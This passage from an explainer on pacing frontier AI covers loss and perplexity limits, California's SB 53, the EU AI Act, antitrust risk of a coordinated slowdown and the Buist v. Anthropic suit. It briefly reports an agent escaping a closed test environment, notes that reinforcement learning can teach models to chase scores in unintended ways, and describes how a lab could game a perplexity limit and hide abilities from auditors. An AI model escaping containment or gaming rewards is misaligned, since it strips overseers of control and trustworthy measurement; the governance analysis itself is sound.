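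Such a limit has an advantage over one on computing power, because labs keep learning to train better models with less of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. Some were the most capable models of their time. A lab could stay under a cap on computing power and still make much more capable models, but if the new methods improved its models' predictions, the improvement would show up in the loss.

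The loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to solve problems, write code and carry out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, so a limit on loss alone would have treated them equally. But GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

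Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, and on 4 December he published Anthropic's own record in return for OpenAI's. But he argues that a limit based on loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could make AI more dangerous, because it can teach a model to chase high scores in ways its developers never intended.

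*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a lab could game a limit on perplexity. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one. A lab could cheat less noticeably by making Z extremely unlikely instead. Suppose one character in 1,000 of the test text is a Z, and a lab alters a model with a perplexity of 3 so that it gives Z a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. The model's measured perplexity rises to about 6, but it is almost as useful as before. To catch such tricks, auditors would have to read the lab's training programs and data and try to bring out abilities that the lab had hidden. Even in its 11-week assessment, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

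Researchers could also go on discovering better training methods while the limit holds, and a lab could apply them all at once when the limit loosens. To use invented figures, a lab that would have cut its loss by 0.01 a month might wait six months and then cut it by 0.06 in a single model, giving safety researchers no time to study the models in between. Thieves could also steal the unused methods and apply them immediately. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods as well. They still think a limit on loss alone would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would provide more time and could loosen gradually.

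OpenAI has not named that third party. On 30 November Altman and Brockman endorsed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ", and proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin notes, they did not say where that threshold should be. Even with a precise threshold, someone must still decide whether people's ability to monitor AI has improved enough to let the labs go beyond it. Cotra thinks the methods for answering that kind of question do not yet exist.

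In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, again including Altman and Brockman, wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Their new proposal requires much less, since a handful of labs could start it, though those labs would need to trust one another's figures.

### Duties with legal force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of the older promises into law. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and regularly send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small amount compared with the at least $30 billion in new funding that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September.

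The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. A lab about to break its own rule can change the rule first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is still an improvement on a voluntary framework, because a lab that no longer wants to follow a rule has to change it publicly instead of quietly ignoring it.

SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including fine-tuning. If McCandlish's figures include fine-tuning, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below that line. The law's general duties would still apply to Anthropic if it had trained even one model above the line, but the requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it.

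The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing such a risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most of the leading labs signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign it in 2025 but is still bound by the Act, because a law, unlike an accord, doesn't require a company's consent.

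Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Developers cannot rewrite the Act, but the Commission's power over a model depends on the model reaching the European market, so a lab that trained a model in California for its own researchers could probably keep it out of the Commission's reach.

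Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes a federal law that would require AI developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over all the work of improving itself, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. Laws in California and Europe already partly cover the risk assessments and tests, but no law in force in either place requires embedded evaluators or makes a lab slow down. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time.

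Amodei's terms for such a law are stricter than a company seeking only protection would choose. According to Mowshowitz, he wants states to remain free to go further than the federal rules in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei warned people not to trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Democrats, many of whom want AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each house. Until a law passes, Anthropic gives up little by supporting one.

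An American law would not bind Chinese labs. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot make any country join such a framework.

### Who can stop a frontier developer

| Arrangement | Who judges | Who can stop a step | What happens on breach | Can the developer rewrite it? |
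|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR, in reports that Anthropic can redact | Anthropic | METR can publish its findings | Yes |
| White House Accord | The company's auditors and board | The company | No legal penalty | It can withdraw |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, then the attorney general | Nobody | A fine of up to $1 million | It can rewrite its framework |
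| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, within the EU market | A fine of up to 3% of turnover | No |

No existing safety body can stop an American lab from training a frontier model or using it internally. The European Commission comes closest, because it can force a model off the European market. China's regulators decide which chatbots companies may release to the Chinese public, though they have mostly focused on political content. A US president or court might find some general power to halt a training run, but neither has a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

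The gap matters most for unreleased models. Anthropic's record of its losses includes three of them, from August, September and November 2026, and the last is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心. A power to stop sales does not cover such models, which a lab can use for its own research.

Labs sometimes pause or slow their work voluntarily. OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. These decisions count in the companies' favour, but they followed incidents, and each company could resume when it saw fit.

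Even without a law, a lab could give an outsider the power to stop it. Anthropic, for example, could sign a contract not to start a large training run, or use the resulting model internally, until METR agreed. It would pay a large deposit to a third party and lose the money if it went ahead without METR's agreement. The contract would be binding because Anthropic could not waive that loss. It would also raise fewer legal problems than a pact among rival labs, since METR does not compete with Anthropic.

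## Competition law and the risk of a cartel

If several labs agree to slow down, they may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they offer customers. AI companies compete largely by releasing better models. If they all agree to release them later, customers get less for their money, much as drivers do when oil producers agree to pump less. Such a deal could also be profitable, because each lab could spend less on research without losing customers to the others.

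### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, mainly "naked restraints", are illegal *per se*, or automatically. In a naked restraint, rivals fix prices, divide up customers or limit output solely to reduce competition. The court considers only whether the agreement existed and does not consider justifications for it.

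Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs their effects. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for instance by making possible a product none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit, or that the harm outweighed the benefit.

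An agreement can do good without helping competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that nobody can defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A lab that defends an agreement by arguing that racing is dangerous makes nearly the same argument as the society.

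The main reason for a joint safety limit, keeping everybody alive, is therefore one that an American court may refuse to consider. The labs would do better to argue that customers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves, so a common test helps them compare products. But that argument supports shared tests, not a shared speed limit. Without a ruling on such a limit, lawyers can only estimate where different agreements would fall:

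| What the labs agree to do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Share safety methods and warnings about incidents | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Use the same tests, with each lab free to decide on release | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Go ahead only if a panel of outsiders approves | Probably rule of reason, with an uncertain result |
| Go ahead only if no rival objects | Either test, with a high risk of losing |
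| Stay below a common limit on capability or speed | Possibly illegal automatically |

A safety body made up of rival developers belongs in the fourth row if it needs consensus to proceed. Consensus is the strictest voting rule for safety, but it also makes the body most like a cartel, because members could block one another's products.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his September essay proposing pacing, where he asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

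Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted an exemption by mid-September.

The Trump administration was hostile to an exemption. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption together. He argued that the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let the protected companies coordinate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

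The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which reports that they had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to carry out a coordinated slowdown. That is a much bigger request than Amodei's for a waiver for conversations, because it would let labs impose a safety limit themselves instead of working one out together and then asking the government to impose it.

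### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. They are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

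*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint, which contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. Within days, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

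Small losses per subscriber could add up to large damages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less for six months. Each subscriber would lose $12. With triple damages and 10 million subscribers, the companies would owe $360 million.

The plaintiffs first have to show an agreement, and a lab can praise a rival's proposal without promising to follow it. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required such complaints to include facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because companies often do similar things independently. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which does not slow anything down. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence of an agreement, but the labs may have been working together only on tests or incident reports.

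It may be even harder to prove that customers lost anything. Because METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, the plaintiffs would have to show that it would have been faster still without the alleged agreement, and then put a price on the difference.

The suit does not allege that the companies' safety worries are fake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs object that the labs went ahead without regulation or an exemption. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for either.

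By early December, no ruling in the case had been widely reported. Even if the case fails, it could change what labs are willing to say. A lab's promise to accept a safety body's rulings once its main rivals do the same is useful, but the lab's lawyers may now worry that a court would treat it as an offer to collude.

### What labs can do without an exemption

Few competition experts seem to want a special exemption for safety cooperation between AI companies. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically varied group of them whether one is needed. The most common answer was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted, because of the engineers' case, that agencies or courts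 are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

Labs can ask the antitrust agencies for guidance before acting on a joint plan. The Department of Justice issues *business review letters*, which state whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. The labs could submit the charter of a proposed safety body, including its voting rule, and change whatever the agency disliked. But customers could still sue after a favourable letter, and the agency could change its mind. The agency's position would also depend on politics. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, says Ferguson has made it plain that Trump decides what the agency does, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution'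 signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

Labs could also work through a standards organisation. Under a 2004 law, courts must apply the rule of reason to such an organisation's standard-setting, and if it notifies the agencies of its work, it is liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. The law does not protect the companies that take part. To qualify, the organisation must be open, balance different interests, allow appeals and decide by consensus, which federal policy defines as general agreement, "not necessarily unanimity". An organisation made up only of frontier labs would fail the balance requirement. A broader one could write a common test for whether a model hides its aims, but its legal position would be weaker if it told every lab to stop training for six months.

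A standards organisation's good reputation does not protect it either. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for the conduct of its volunteers. One of them, an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device, had helped arrange an official letter implying that a newcomer's device was dangerous. His company's salespeople then used the letter to discourage customers from buying the newcomer's device.

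Rules made by government allow the most coordination between labs. A lab that obeys a legal limit on the pace of AI development is not colluding with anyone, and rivals are allowed to lobby together for such a law, even for selfish reasons. Several proposals would start with less than a limit on pace. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding safety standards set by the government and for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

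A state cannot exempt a regulatory board from competition law just by creating it and appointing members of the industry. North Carolina's dental board, on which six of the eight members were practising dentists, told people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board could not claim the state's immunity from competition law, because no state official actively supervised it. If California created an AI safety board and filled it with lab executives, state officials would have to review the board's decisions for it to have immunity.

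Finally, each lab can bind itself separately, for example through a contract that lets METR stop its training runs. If every lab did this independently, METR could in effect set a common limit. But if the labs first agreed among themselves to sign, a court could treat the contracts as a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, in which rivals coordinate through a shared partner. The safest option legally is for a lab to sign first, without any assurance that others will follow.

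### European law

The European Union's main competition rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers agreements that limit "technical development". A joint slowdown closely fits that description. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The case is also a warning about safety agreements, because the technology the companies held back would have protected the public.

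An agreement can still be legal in Europe if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it. These conditions give labs a clearer legal defence than American law does, because the Commission counts some benefits to society if the product's customers share in them, and customers would share in the benefit of a lower risk of extinction. But the labs would have to prove that their limit was indispensable, and a pact between all the leading developers might not leave enough competition.

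### Would the incumbents write rules to suit themselves?

A lawful safety body could still serve the interests of the companies it oversees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to be much weaker than bank supervisors, who have the government's backing. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employee at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers paid evaluators equally well, the evaluators would depend on those backers. Karpf expects the evaluators' relationship with Anthropic to resemble that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with Enron, the energy company whose books it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

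Khan similarly calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to legislate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but still want structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

The strongest reply is that without rules, incumbents already decide everything. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to read it carefully, but it doesn't prove the rule is bad, and some safety rules would hurt the leader most. If one lab's best model scores 100 on a capability index and a challenger's scores 80, a rule that nobody may exceed 110 would let the challenger catch up completely. A rule that each lab may improve by 10% a year would allow scores of 110 and 88 after a year, widening the gap from 20 points to 22. An expensive audit would also favour the leader,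 since $50 million is half of a start-up's $100 million budget but less than 0.2% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise.

Ferguson's objection therefore applies to some safety rules much more than others. An equal cap on capability for all developers, with audits paid for by a common fund, would do little to protect established companies from new competitors. Amodei's terms for a federal law also go beyond what a company seeking only that protection would want. But Karpf's point about revision still stands, because Anthropic has already dropped one safety promise and could drop its support for these terms before they become law.

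METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence against Karpf's prediction about evaluators. But evaluators have had this kind of access for only a few months, and it may be years before they start leaving for jobs at the labs.

### Members, records and votes

Control of a safety body can depend on who turns up to vote. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving plastic pipe. They won by 394 votes to 390. A body with fixed seats would prevent this, and it could bar members from working for a lab for some years after they leave. Good salaries would also help keep evaluators independent. Karpf puts entry-level pay at Anthropic at about $400,000 a year, so 100 evaluators on the same pay would cost $40 million a year. If the labs funded this through a compulsory levy, no lab could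 reward a lenient evaluator or stop paying a strict one.

The body could publish each vote with its reasons, so that outsiders could check whether it refused newcomers more often than established labs for similar risks. It should withhold details such as labs' training plans, which rivals can use to coordinate or to race harder. Labs would therefore have to send such information to the body's independent staff, not to representatives of other labs, and the staff should decide what to redact.

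Rival labs could give evidence but have no vote on individual projects. In the seven-member body imagined at the start, the voters would then be two scientists, two officials and one person representing the public. Requiring all five to agree would still be very strict, but no lab could use the rule to block a competitor, and labs could not trade approvals with one another. The agreement to obey the body might still need legal protection, though a court would have less reason to treat the body's decisions as those of a cartel.

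The independence of outside votes depends on who chooses the outsiders. If labs nominate the scientists, they can pick sympathetic ones without paying anybody. A scientific academy could choose them instead, and a lottery could choose the public's representative. It is harder to keep the officials independent, because a government that wants to win a race with China, or to punish a particular company, can appoint people who will vote accordingly.
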